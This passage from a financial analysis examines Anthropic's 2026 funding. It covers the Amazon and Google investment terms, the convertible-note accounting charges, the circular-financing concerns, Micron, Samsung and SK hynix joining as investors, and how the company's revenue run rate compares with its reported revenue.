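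Google and Microsoft were the only large cloud companies besides Amazon known to have promised Anthropic money. Microsoft had committed up to $5 billion in November 2025, and Forge lists it among the Series G investors, so it had probably paid some of that by February. Unless an unnamed cloud company also took part, Google must have supplied at least half of the $10 billion.

Google's total investment supports the same conclusion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the IPO. Fortune reported that Google committed $10 billion immediately in April. If that was Google's only payment of 2026 before the IPO, it must have invested about $13 billion in earlier years. Forge puts everything Anthropic raised before its Series E at only about $3 billion, and does not list Google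 in Series E, F or G. Forge may not count notes that had yet to become shares, but the gap of about $10 billion seems a lot for that to explain.

If Google invested $10 billion in April and another $10 billion in May, that would leave a more believable $3 billion for the earlier years. Google, like Amazon, would then have invested once before the Series H and again in it. This is an inference from totals, and Forge lists Amazon but not Google among the key investors in the Series H.

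### What depends on milestones

Most of the money in the April agreements was conditional.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate investment | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Conditional money | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion |
| Condition | Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity | Anthropic reaches revenue targets |
| Option to buy shares | Up to $5 billion in later rounds | Up to $10 billion at the IPO price |

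None of Amazon's $20 billion is available at the start. Parts of it become available as Amazon delivers capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to take the money. In return, Anthropic would give Amazon new convertible notes before a listing and common stock afterwards. The arrangement expires 30 months after a listing or similar event, or about May 2029 if that period began with the November IPO. The Series H purchase reduced the remaining amount to $15 billion.

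In Amazon's case, the "milestones" are deliveries Amazon must make rather than tests for Anthropic, so Anthropic can draw the money at about the time its bills for the new capacity start to rise.

Rijo reports that the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 tie $30 billion of Google's funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. Google therefore has to provide more money if Anthropic meets those targets, which is when Anthropic can most easily raise money elsewhere.

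Google also used its option, buying about $10 billion of shares at the IPO price in November. EconoTimes reports that any such purchase would reduce the amount left under a linked financing agreement. If that is the $30 billion agreement and Google had made no other payments under it, up to $20 billion remained. If Google's Series H money also counted against the agreement, as Amazon's did against its own, only $10 billion remained.

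### Shares at February's price

Press reports in April put the deals at a valuation of $350 billion. That was the pre-money valuation of the Series G, so it fits Amazon's description of its April shares. At the main Series G price of $259.14 a share:

- Shares bought: $5 billion ÷ $259.14 = 19.3 million
- Value at the Series H price: 19.3 million × $589.01 = $11.4 billion
- Paper gain: $6.4 billion

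Amazon made that gain in less than six weeks. The price is surprising because venture firms were offering to invest at about $800 billion that same month. Anthropic was also getting a large supply contract from Amazon, and may have sold the shares cheaply as part of its payment for the capacity. Or the companies may have agreed on the price in February, when the market valuation was $350 billion, and taken two months to finish the paperwork. Other buyers also got the February valuation in early April, when employees sold shares.

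Google's price is less clear from the public record. If Google paid $259.14 each for its April shares, its $10 billion bought 38.6 million shares, worth $22.7 billion at the Series H price.

### How much of the $65 billion was raised at $965 billion

The cloud companies apparently paid the full May price of $589.01 a share for their $15 billion of the round. Forge lists no Series H shares at February's price of $259.14, and Amazon's cheaper purchase in April was not part of the $65 billion. If the $15 billion had gone in at February's price, the $965 billion valuation would have been misleading. At $589.01 a share, Amazon's $5 billion would have bought about 8.5 million shares.

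Amazon describes its Series H shares as non-voting, which also makes it more likely that H-1 and H-2 have different voting rights. H-2 raised $18.2 billion, so it could include the whole $15 billion from the cloud companies and about $3 billion from other business partners.

Amazon's accounts strengthen the case that Anthropic created the remaining $5.5 billion of shares, at the lower prices of $20.93 and $50.48, so that Amazon could convert its notes. At the end of March, Amazon valued the Anthropic notes it still held at $42.2 billion, of which $36.3 billion was unrealised gain. The other $5.9 billion is roughly what Amazon had paid for them, and it is close to $5.5 billion. If the shares were for converting the notes, they brought in no new cash.

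On this reading the $65 billion divides as follows:

| Part of the round | Amount | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Investors other than cloud companies | About $44.5 billion | $589.01 |
| Amazon and other cloud companies | $15 billion | $589.01 |
| Shares apparently meant for older notes | About $5.5 billion | $20.93 and $50.48 |

"$65 billion at $965 billion" overstates the money raised at that price by about $5.5 billion. The $44.5 billion is the best evidence that the price was real, since most of those investors had nothing to sell to Anthropic. Amazon's $5 billion is weaker evidence because, although Amazon chose to buy at $589.01, the purchase reduced the money that Anthropic could later demand from it.

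### The 12% cap and the shares without votes

Amazon can convert its notes only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived the limit for the IPO, according to Lichtenberg, but chose not to. Yet Amazon held 14.6% of the shares after the IPO, and Google held 13.4%.

The two percentages are probably based on different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares in existence. The $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, a count that presumably includes shares promised to employees and noteholders. Amazon had about 11% of that larger total. The limit may also exclude shares that Amazon bought for cash.

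If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. The notes would therefore convert into about 1.54 billion shares, worth about $128 billion at the IPO price. Cape Fear Advisors counted 1.84 billion shares from the notes, while Lichtenberg's figures come from the final prospectus.

All of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, the non-voting stock that Anthropic's business partners hold, so Amazon can't use its stake to elect directors. Class N has the same financial rights as the Class A stock sold to the public. According to Anthropic, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders' fixed 50.1% of the vote would limit the influence of anyone who bought Amazon's stake.

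As suppliers, the cloud companies can influence Anthropic without votes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in, and that they may learn enough about its operations to help their own rival products. It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The lack of votes does little to address her concern, because these conflicts come from the supply contracts and resale agreements.

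### Why the rising share price produced a loss at Anthropic

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including a $72.4 billion charge it took because its shares had become more valuable. Its operating loss, which excludes financing items, was $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

The $1 billion note in the earlier example converts into 20 million shares at $50 each. Those shares are worth $5.2 billion at the Series G price and $11.8 billion at the Series H price. The company hasn't borrowed any more money, but what it owes the lender is now worth $6.6 billion more. If it carries the note at fair value (an estimate of what the note would sell for), it has to record that $6.6 billion as a loss.

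No cash leaves the company. When the lender converts, the debt disappears and the lender becomes a shareholder. Mowshowitz dismisses the $80 billion loss for this reason, calling the notes "already de facto converted". That is slightly overstated, since Amazon kept many of its notes after the IPO. The charge also reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because the lender can buy shares at a small fraction of the market price.

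EconoTimes reports that the $72.4 billion in obligations covered convertible notes, derivative liabilities and simple agreements for future equity (SAFEs). A derivative liability can arise when a company promises to sell shares at a price that later turns out to be low. Under a SAFE, an investor pays now and receives shares in a later round.

Amazon was the largest known noteholder, and its accounts allow a rough estimate of its part of the charge. If its $42.2 billion of notes rose in value in line with the share price between the Series G and the Series H, they gained about $54 billion in the second quarter, or about three-quarters of the $72.4 billion charge. However, Amazon may have converted some notes during the quarter, and its March valuation may already have anticipated a higher price. Technopolis News reported that Google also held notes, which may account for some of the rest.

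### Why it produced a gain at Amazon

Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter on Anthropic preferred shares it already owned. This gain measures something different from Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge, which came from notes and similar promises.

Amazon accounts for the two holdings differently. It treats the notes as debt securities that it might sell, so when they rise in value, the gain goes straight into shareholders' equity and does not count as profit until Amazon converts or sells them. Amazon revalues its preferred shares when it sees a new price for them, normally in a funding round, and counts any gain as profit. Anthropic records no matching loss on the preferred shares, because a company does not revalue stock it has already issued.

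Amazon's gains therefore arrived in jumps:

| Quarter of 2026 | Gain on Anthropic preferred shares | Amazon's net income |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $12.3 billion | $30.3 billion |
| April to June | $50.5 billion | $62.6 billion |
| July to September | Apparently little or none | $20.7 billion |

Most of a further $4.5 billion gain in the first quarter came from converting some of the notes. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mainly from Anthropic. Amazon's operating income from all its businesses, including shops and cloud services, was $27.5 billion.

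The third-quarter entry is an inference. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments over the first nine months of the year, and its gains on Anthropic shares in the first two quarters add up to $62.8 billion. Anthropic did not announce a new round between July and September, so Amazon had no new price for valuing its shares. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's profit fell slightly in that quarter, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

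These profits brought Amazon no cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. The gains also don't independently confirm Anthropic's valuation, because Amazon based them on the price that Series H investors had just paid.

Lichtenberg also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has recorded a $117 billion unrealised gain on its private stake. Before the IPO purchase, Google owned about 1.65 billion of today's shares, which would have been worth only about $97 billion at the Series H price, so Alphabet must have used a higher price or included gains on other companies.

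### How much the cloud companies had gained by November

At the $83 IPO price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Together the two companies had invested $51 billion, including Google's $10 billion purchase at the IPO, so their paper gain was roughly $260 billion, excluding Amazon's unconverted notes.

Most of Amazon's gain comes from money it invested early. The table shows what each $1 billion became, assuming Anthropic split its shares ten for one before listing.

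| When Amazon committed $1 billion | Price per share before the split | Worth at the Series H price | Worth at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 notes | $20.93 | $28.1 billion | $39.7 billion |
| 2024 notes | $50.48 | $11.7 billion | $16.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $259.14 | $2.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $589.01 | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |

The 2023 investment was a risky bet on a young company, and anyone who had bought at that price would have earned the same return. The gain on the April 2026 purchase is harder to explain as a reward for risk, because other investors were ready to pay more than twice the price.

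### The circular financing objection

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that buys the supplier's products. Critics worry that the same dollars then appear as investment, sales and evidence of demand.

Amazon's April purchase shows how this could work, under the simplifying assumptions that Anthropic spends the whole $5 billion on Amazon's cloud and that Amazon earns its usual cloud profit margin, which was about 39% in the third quarter.

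1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion and receives shares.
2. Anthropic pays the $5 billion back for computing capacity.
3. Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud sales and about $1.9 billion of operating profit.
4. New investors see that Anthropic has secured more capacity and pay a higher price for its shares.
5. Amazon raises the value of its own shares and reports a further gain of $6.4 billion.

Amazon has now reported $8.3 billion of profit before tax, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything from either of them. It has about $3.1 billion less cash, because it had to pay to run the data centres. Each transaction is real and legal. But if investors take the cloud sales as proof of demand for AI and value Anthropic higher because of them, they are counting demand that Amazon partly funded itself.

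Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which adds to the concern. It invested $15 billion in OpenAI in early 2026 and agreed to invest up to $35 billion more, while OpenAI committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud on top of an earlier $38 billion. At the end of March, Amazon's customers had contracted for about $364 billion of services it had yet to deliver, mostly in the cloud. Anthropic then promised to spend at least $110 billion over ten years. If OpenAI had used little of its commitment by then, about half of the combined total would come from two companies that Amazon partly owns.

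Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is more directly circular, because Broadcom is financing its own customer's purchases. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and, according to Rijo, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion rent bill would grow to about $1.56 billion if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. Broadcom loses money if Anthropic can't eventually pay.

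### The replies, and what would settle the matter

One reply is that outsiders supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, so even if all five were investors, about three-quarters would have come from other customers. A large part of the revenue reaches Anthropic through the cloud companies' own marketplaces, which complicates this argument, but in most of those sales the cloud company is passing on a payment from a business that wanted Claude.

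The cash figures are stronger evidence against the circular pattern in the example above. In the first half, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, so customers' payments covered its running costs, including the computing it paid for in cash. Anthropic also still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it had not sent most of the investors' money back to Amazon or to anyone else.

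The money Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic could still return to them later as payment for cloud capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with the two companies over periods of up to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. The $51 billion they have invested would cover about 22% of that. Another $35 billion, the most that seems to remain under the conditional agreements, would bring the share to 37%. Anthropic needs customers or other investors to pay for the rest, so Amazon and Google can't be sustaining the arrangement alone. But at 37%, they would still be funding a substantial part of their own sales.

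Defenders also point out that suppliers have long financed their buyers. Carmakers lend to people who buy cars, and aircraft manufacturers sometimes help airlines pay for planes. The practice is common but not always safe. In the late 1990s, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new phone companies and took large losses when many of those companies failed. Vendor finance works if the buyer can earn enough from its own customers to pay, and the argument over Anthropic is mainly about whether it can.

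More detailed accounts from Anthropic would help test the claim that its investors are manufacturing demand. It could report what Amazon, Google and Microsoft spend on Claude for their own use separately from what they pass on from other customers. If their own use were a small part of Anthropic's revenue, the claim would be much weaker.

Amazon has been reporting the remaining $15 billion of its conditional money in its quarterly accounts, which gives readers another way to check whether Anthropic's customers are paying for its capacity. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. If Anthropic pays that from its operating cash flow without drawing on Amazon's money, its customers are paying for the capacity. If it draws $10 billion from Amazon in the same year because its operating cash flow has turned negative, Amazon is funding most of its own sales to Anthropic.

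## Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as investors

The memory chip makers Micron, of the United States, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, of South Korea, also joined the round. Like the cloud companies, they supply something Anthropic needs, though Anthropic gets most of this memory inside computers it rents from others. In May Anthropic called the three "strategic infrastructure partners" but did not say how much any of them had invested. It mentioned "relationships" that would help it add compute reliably, but no supply contract. Micron, Anthropic's prospectus and press reports later gave more details, though many of the press reports cite unnamed sources.

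### Why memory limits the speed of a language model

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package. Thousands of short connections link the two, so the processor can read data much faster than from ordinary memory. Micron's newest HBM has 12 layers, according to S&P Global (2026).

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights are too large to keep on the processor, so it fetches them from memory every time.

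Take a model with 100 gigabytes of weights, hardware that reads 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) a second, and one request at a time:

- Time per token: 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds, or 12.5 milliseconds
- Speed: 1 ÷ 0.0125 = 80 tokens a second

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. If each weight is one byte, the model has 100 billion weights and needs about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A processor that does 2 quadrillion operations a second finishes them in 0.1 milliseconds and sits idle for the rest of the 12.5 milliseconds. A faster processor would therefore barely help, but doubling the memory speed would cut the time to 6.25 milliseconds and double the output.

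AI companies reduce this cost by serving many requests together. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for every request in the group. With 50 requests, each reading produces 50 tokens. The total is then 4,000 tokens a second, although each user still gets 80 a second.

Grouping requests works less well when conversations are long, because the system keeps a working record of each conversation in the same memory and rereads it for every token. If each of the 50 records takes up 2 gigabytes, the processor has another 100 gigabytes to read, which doubles the time per token to 25 milliseconds and cuts total output to 2,000 tokens a second. Real systems are more complicated, because they spread a model over several chips and many models use only some of their weights for each token. But the size and speed of the memory still affect how many customers a chip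 can serve. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, called memory and storage "central to how efficiently we can train and serve Claude" in a Micron press release (2026).

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is stacked DRAM, the working memory in computers, and the same companies make both. When they devote more factory space to HBM, they have less for ordinary DRAM. AI data centres also buy large amounts of NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

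SK hynix's results show how sharply prices rose. The table shows changes from the previous quarter, taken from SK증권's *SK 하이닉스 2Q26 Conference call* (2026), a Korean brokerage note that combines company data with the broker's estimates.

| Quarter | DRAM price | DRAM volume | NAND price | NAND volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | +24% | +1% | +33% | +11% |
| January to March 2026 | +64% | 0% | +74% | −11% |
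| April to June 2026 | +29% | +9% | +54% | +14% |

Over the three quarters, SK hynix's average DRAM price rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level and its average NAND price to about 3.6 times, while it sold only about 10% more DRAM and 13% more NAND. The prices are averages across all its products, so a shift towards expensive types such as HBM would account for part of the increase. In the second quarter, the company's operating profit was 76% of its revenue. Samsung's operating profit rose 1,800% from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Samsung operating profit up 1,800% in second quarter on AI boom* (2026).

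SK hynix had 56.4% of the HBM market in the first quarter, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Registration filing summary* (2026). Samsung's and Micron's shares are less certain. 金融界's *Anthropic自研芯片正式落地，携手三星SK海力士，500亿布局AI算力* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese news article, puts Samsung and SK hynix together at about 80%, which would leave roughly 24% for Samsung and 20% for Micron.

Micron and SK hynix expected the memory shortage to last. Micron's managers told investors in June that supply would stay tight beyond 2027. SK hynix's chairman said that month that the shortage could continue until 2030, and the company planned to double its capacity, according to a news briefing carried with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. Such forecasts help memory makers, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. Morningstar's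 *Forget SpaceX*, however, cited warnings that new production would ease the shortage and probably lower prices.

### What each company invested

Micron confirmed on 22 June that it had invested in the Series H, but neither company disclosed the amount. The main evidence for the Korean companies' investments is *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* (Kim, 2026), which cites unnamed industry sources. They put Samsung's investment at several trillion won and called it the largest of the three. In November, *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) described the Samsung and SK hynix investments as reportedly worth billions of dollars each.

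At the exchange rate Lee uses, 1 trillion won is about $750 million. If "several trillion" means three, Samsung invested about $2.2 billion, which would have bought 3.8 million shares at $589.01, or about 0.2% of Anthropic. An investment of that size would be about the same as the reported minimum for each lead investor.

The share classes suggest that the press figures may be too high. If H-2 was the class for business partners, the cloud companies' $15 billion would leave only about $3.2 billion of it for all three memory makers. That would cover Samsung's $2.2 billion and about $1 billion for SK hynix and Micron together, but not "billions of dollars each." However, H-2's role is a guess, and the memory makers could have bought H-1 shares.

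SK Telecom, which belongs to the same business group as SK hynix, has a separate, older stake. It invested $100 million in 2023 and later raised the total to about $200 million. Lee values its 38.6 million shares at about $3.75 billion on the first day of trading. SK hynix paid the May price, so its return must be far smaller.

Micron's second investment is the only one with a confirmed amount. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Micron bought $1 billion of shares in the private placement that accompanied the November IPO. It paid the public price of $83 a share for 12,048,192 shares, about 0.09% of the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists the other buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All seven buyers received non-voting shares. Samsung and SK hynix did not take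 part.

### The supply agreements

Micron announced its investment and its supply agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, 25 days after Anthropic announced the round. The agreement covers memory and storage products for data centres. The companies will also study how memory performs when Anthropic's models run, and Micron expects the work to improve speed, energy use and the cost of producing tokens. Micron already uses Claude for coding, engineering and manufacturing. According to Herald Business' *Circular-trading concerns raised as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix also join Series H*, the companies did not disclose how much memory Anthropic would buy.

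A direct agreement with a memory maker is unusual for a company that rents most of its computers. When Anthropic rents a server from Amazon or Google, the memory is already installed and paid for. Herald Business took the Micron deal as a sign that Anthropic was moving towards its own data centres. Anthropic would also need HBM for any chip it designed itself. It has reason to worry about supply even when it rents. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that the S-1 describes how much of its capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia.

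The evidence for agreements with the Korean companies is weaker. SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won, appearing with Dario Amodei at an AI event in San Francisco in July, said that Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make its own chips, according to 高 in *Anthropic也要自研AI芯片了！已向SK海力士寻求供应*. Yu (2026), in *From models to chips*, describes the request as ranging from early design planning to buying components. The AI-generated article from 金融界 reports that Amodei said Anthropic had signed supply agreements with both Samsung and SK hynix, but it gives no terms. Such agreements are plausible, but Micron's is the only one here that a company document confirms.

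### Whether Samsung will make an Anthropic chip

Anthropic credited its three partners with a role in supplying "logic chips", which do the calculating, as well as memory. Samsung is the only one of the three with a large foundry business, which makes logic chips that other companies design. The day after the announcement, The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* took the mention of logic chips as a hint that Samsung might make a chip for Claude.

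In early July the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced, along with its packaging plants, according to 이데일리's *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 파운드리와 AI 칩 생산 검토* (2026). On 14 July Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relayed an unconfirmed report that Samsung had won the contract and hoped it would help its foundry business out of its losses. Three weeks later Anthropic had made its chip project official, but 조 (2026), in *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'*, still treated Samsung's order as an open question, so the 14 July report was probably premature.

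TSMC, Samsung's main competitor in this business, bought $500 million of Anthropic shares in November. The purchase does not rule Samsung out, because TSMC already makes many of the chips Anthropic rents and had its own reasons to invest.

### What a small stake can secure

A 0.2% stake in Anthropic does not oblige a memory maker to deliver anything, and it is too small to change whom the memory maker sells to. If Samsung owned 0.2% of Anthropic and had no supply contract with it, Samsung would do better to sell a batch of memory to a rival AI developer that offered $100 million more than Anthropic. Even if losing the batch reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion, Samsung's stake would lose only $2 million.

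Samsung has previously invested in one of its own suppliers. Kim recalls that in 2012 it bought about 700 billion won of shares in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and later sold them for roughly eight times as much. Samsung's competitors Intel and TSMC also bought ASML shares that year, and Samsung's stake did not give it exclusive access to the machines. Similarly, Anthropic accepted money from all three memory makers and can still buy from whichever offers the best terms.

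Long-term purchase contracts create firmer obligations. *Micron Signs Up 16 “Strategic Customer Agreements” For Memory* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Micron had signed 16 of them by late June, each for five years and with no right to cancel. According to S&P Global, customers backed their commitments with $22 billion, about $18 billion of it in cash deposits and the rest in letters of credit, which are a bank's promise to pay. The deposits are tied to take-or-pay terms, which require a customer to pay for the agreed amount even if it doesn't want the chips. Micron can spend the deposits as it likes. Anthropic may be one of the 16 customers, but neither company has published the terms of their agreement.

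Customers pay Micron in advance under those contracts, but in the Series H Micron paid Anthropic. This is surprising because sellers usually have the stronger position in a shortage. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's shares were also scarce, since more investors wanted them than it had planned for. Anthropic may have used places in the round to get the attention of suppliers whose largest customers bought much more memory than it did. Micron described the supply deal, the design work and the investment as parts of one agreement, which fits this explanation, though it did not say whether any part depended on another.

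AMD, which designs AI processors, explicitly tied its investment to a hardware supply agreement with Anthropic. The agreement, signed in July, includes commitments to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock, and the $2.5 billion AMD invested in November counted towards them. Herald Business criticized Micron's deal as circular financing, because Anthropic could spend Micron's investment on Micron's products. The amounts are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much of its own memory Micron is paying for.

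Unlike a shareholding, a contract could also leave Anthropic overpaying for memory. If it had agreed to pay $1 billion a year at 2026 prices and the market price then halved, it would overpay by $500 million a year unless the contract let the price adjust. The memory makers' profits already depend on AI spending, and owning Anthropic shares adds to that risk because a slump would probably push down memory prices and Anthropic's share price together. Take-or-pay terms would protect their sales only while their customers could afford to pay.

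## The $47 billion run rate and the comparison with OpenAI's revenue

Whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers depends on how much customers spend on Claude. In May, the only figure it gave the public for that spending was a run rate of more than $47 billion a year, and it published no accounts to check the figure against. An OpenAI executive had already told her staff that Anthropic inflated its run rate. Readers can test both the figure and the accusation against the accounts Anthropic published in October and November.

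### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Three days after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison posted a definition that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from an unnamed person. According to Willison (2026), the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, and multiply by 13.
2. Take one month of subscription fees, and multiply by 12.
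3. Add the two results.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic confirmed the method in November in the second amendment to its S-1. A 28-day window always includes four of each day of the week, so a month with an extra weekend does not distort the result. Thirteen such windows make 364 days.

Anthropic did not publish the split behind the $47 billion. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. With the same split in May, the sum would have been:

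- Usage: $2.89 billion in 28 days × 13 = $37.6 billion
- Subscriptions: $783 million in a month × 12 = $9.4 billion
- Total: $47 billion

The multiplication magnifies any unusual month. If customers spent an extra $500 million on one burst of work and then stopped, the run rate would rise by $6.5 billion and fall back four weeks later. Anthropic cautions in the filing that holidays can move the figure. The figure also relies on internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

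Before May, the journalist Peers complained in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic and OpenAI kept reporting monthly or annualised revenue, which was not exactly what investors needed. He wanted both companies to go public soon so that they would have to publish proper accounts.

### From $9 billion to $47 billion in five months

InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was $14 billion when Anthropic announced the Series G in February 2026, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. The rate more than doubled in the eight weeks after the Series G and rose another 57% within the next seven weeks.

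InterCapital also reports that Dario Amodei told CNBC the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter. That can't be literally true, since the accounts show revenue at 2.3 times the previous quarter's. He was probably giving an annualized rate, because the run rate roughly tripled during the quarter and tripling four times gives 81-fold growth.

*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes most of the growth to business customers and Claude Code. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, called Claude Code the biggest catalyst in an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February, about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time. Rolfes also pointed to customers deploying more agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps.

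Agents raise revenue quickly because customers pay for every token the model reads or writes. A person who asks a chatbot one question might use 2,000 tokens. An agent fixing a software bug might take 50 steps and reread 20,000 tokens of code and notes at each one, for a total of one million. At the same price per token, the agent's work costs 500 times as much. Real bills differ, partly because AI companies often charge less for text a model has already read. But a business that uses agents can multiply its spending on Claude without hiring anyone or buying another subscription.

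### Testing the claim against the accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to S-1 figures reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The quarterly figures below come from the same filing and its first amendment. Those for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtracting the other published figures.

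| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | $1.5 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | $3.1 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion |
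| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue works out at $46.2 billion a year, very close to the $47 billion run rate it claimed in the middle of that quarter. Sales were rising throughout, so a stricter test has to allow for growth. If the run rate had climbed in a straight line from $30 billion at the start of April to $47 billion in mid-May and $64 billion at the end of June, it would have averaged $47 billion, and the quarter's revenue would have been $11.75 billion. Anthropic's reported revenue was less than 2% below that.

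The $47 billion run rate was more than five times Anthropic's actual revenue over the previous year. The company had revenue of $8.9 billion in the four quarters to the end of March, the last full quarters before the round.

The $47 billion run rate was too low to predict sales in the following months. At that pace, Anthropic would have taken in $11.75 billion between July and September, but it took in $17 billion. The $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was about twice that year's sales and well below the $33.2 billion in sales over the next nine months.

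Series H investors had more financial information than the public. According to Augment Pulse, the Wall Street Journal reported in May, from figures Anthropic had shared with investors, that revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and that the company expected $10.9 billion in the second. Zitron, a critic of AI companies' finances, mocked the certainty of a forecast made about halfway through the quarter in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. Anthropic beat the revenue forecast by 6%.

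### Gross and net revenue on a $100 sale

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. A customer pays the cloud company, which keeps a share and passes on the rest. Anthropic reports gross revenue, meaning it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Net revenue would include only the part Anthropic receives.

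Take a $100 sale in which, for illustration, the cloud company keeps $15 and Anthropic spends $45 on running the model.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $85 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $15 | None |
| Cost of running the model | $45 | $45 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 47% |

Anthropic ends up with the same money whether it counts revenue gross or net. Gross counting makes the company look larger but less profitable, so an investor who values companies on their sales will pay more if it counts gross.

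OpenAI counts some of its partner sales net, meaning it records only its own share. Citing unnamed sources, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that this share is 20 cents of each $1 sold through a cloud partner. A $100 sale would therefore add $20 to OpenAI's revenue but $100 to Anthropic's, which counts the full sale.

Under US accounting rules, the method depends on which company controls the service before the customer gets it, so a company can't simply choose the more flattering method. Signs of control include being responsible for making the service work and being free to set its price. The company in control is the principal and reports the whole sale, while an agent, which only arranges for someone else to provide the service, reports its fee.

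Anthropic regards itself as the principal, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. Its case is reasonable because the customer has picked Claude by name and only Anthropic can build or change the model. But the customer pays the cloud company and may have no contract with Anthropic. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the SEC. So Anthropic and OpenAI could both be following the rules.

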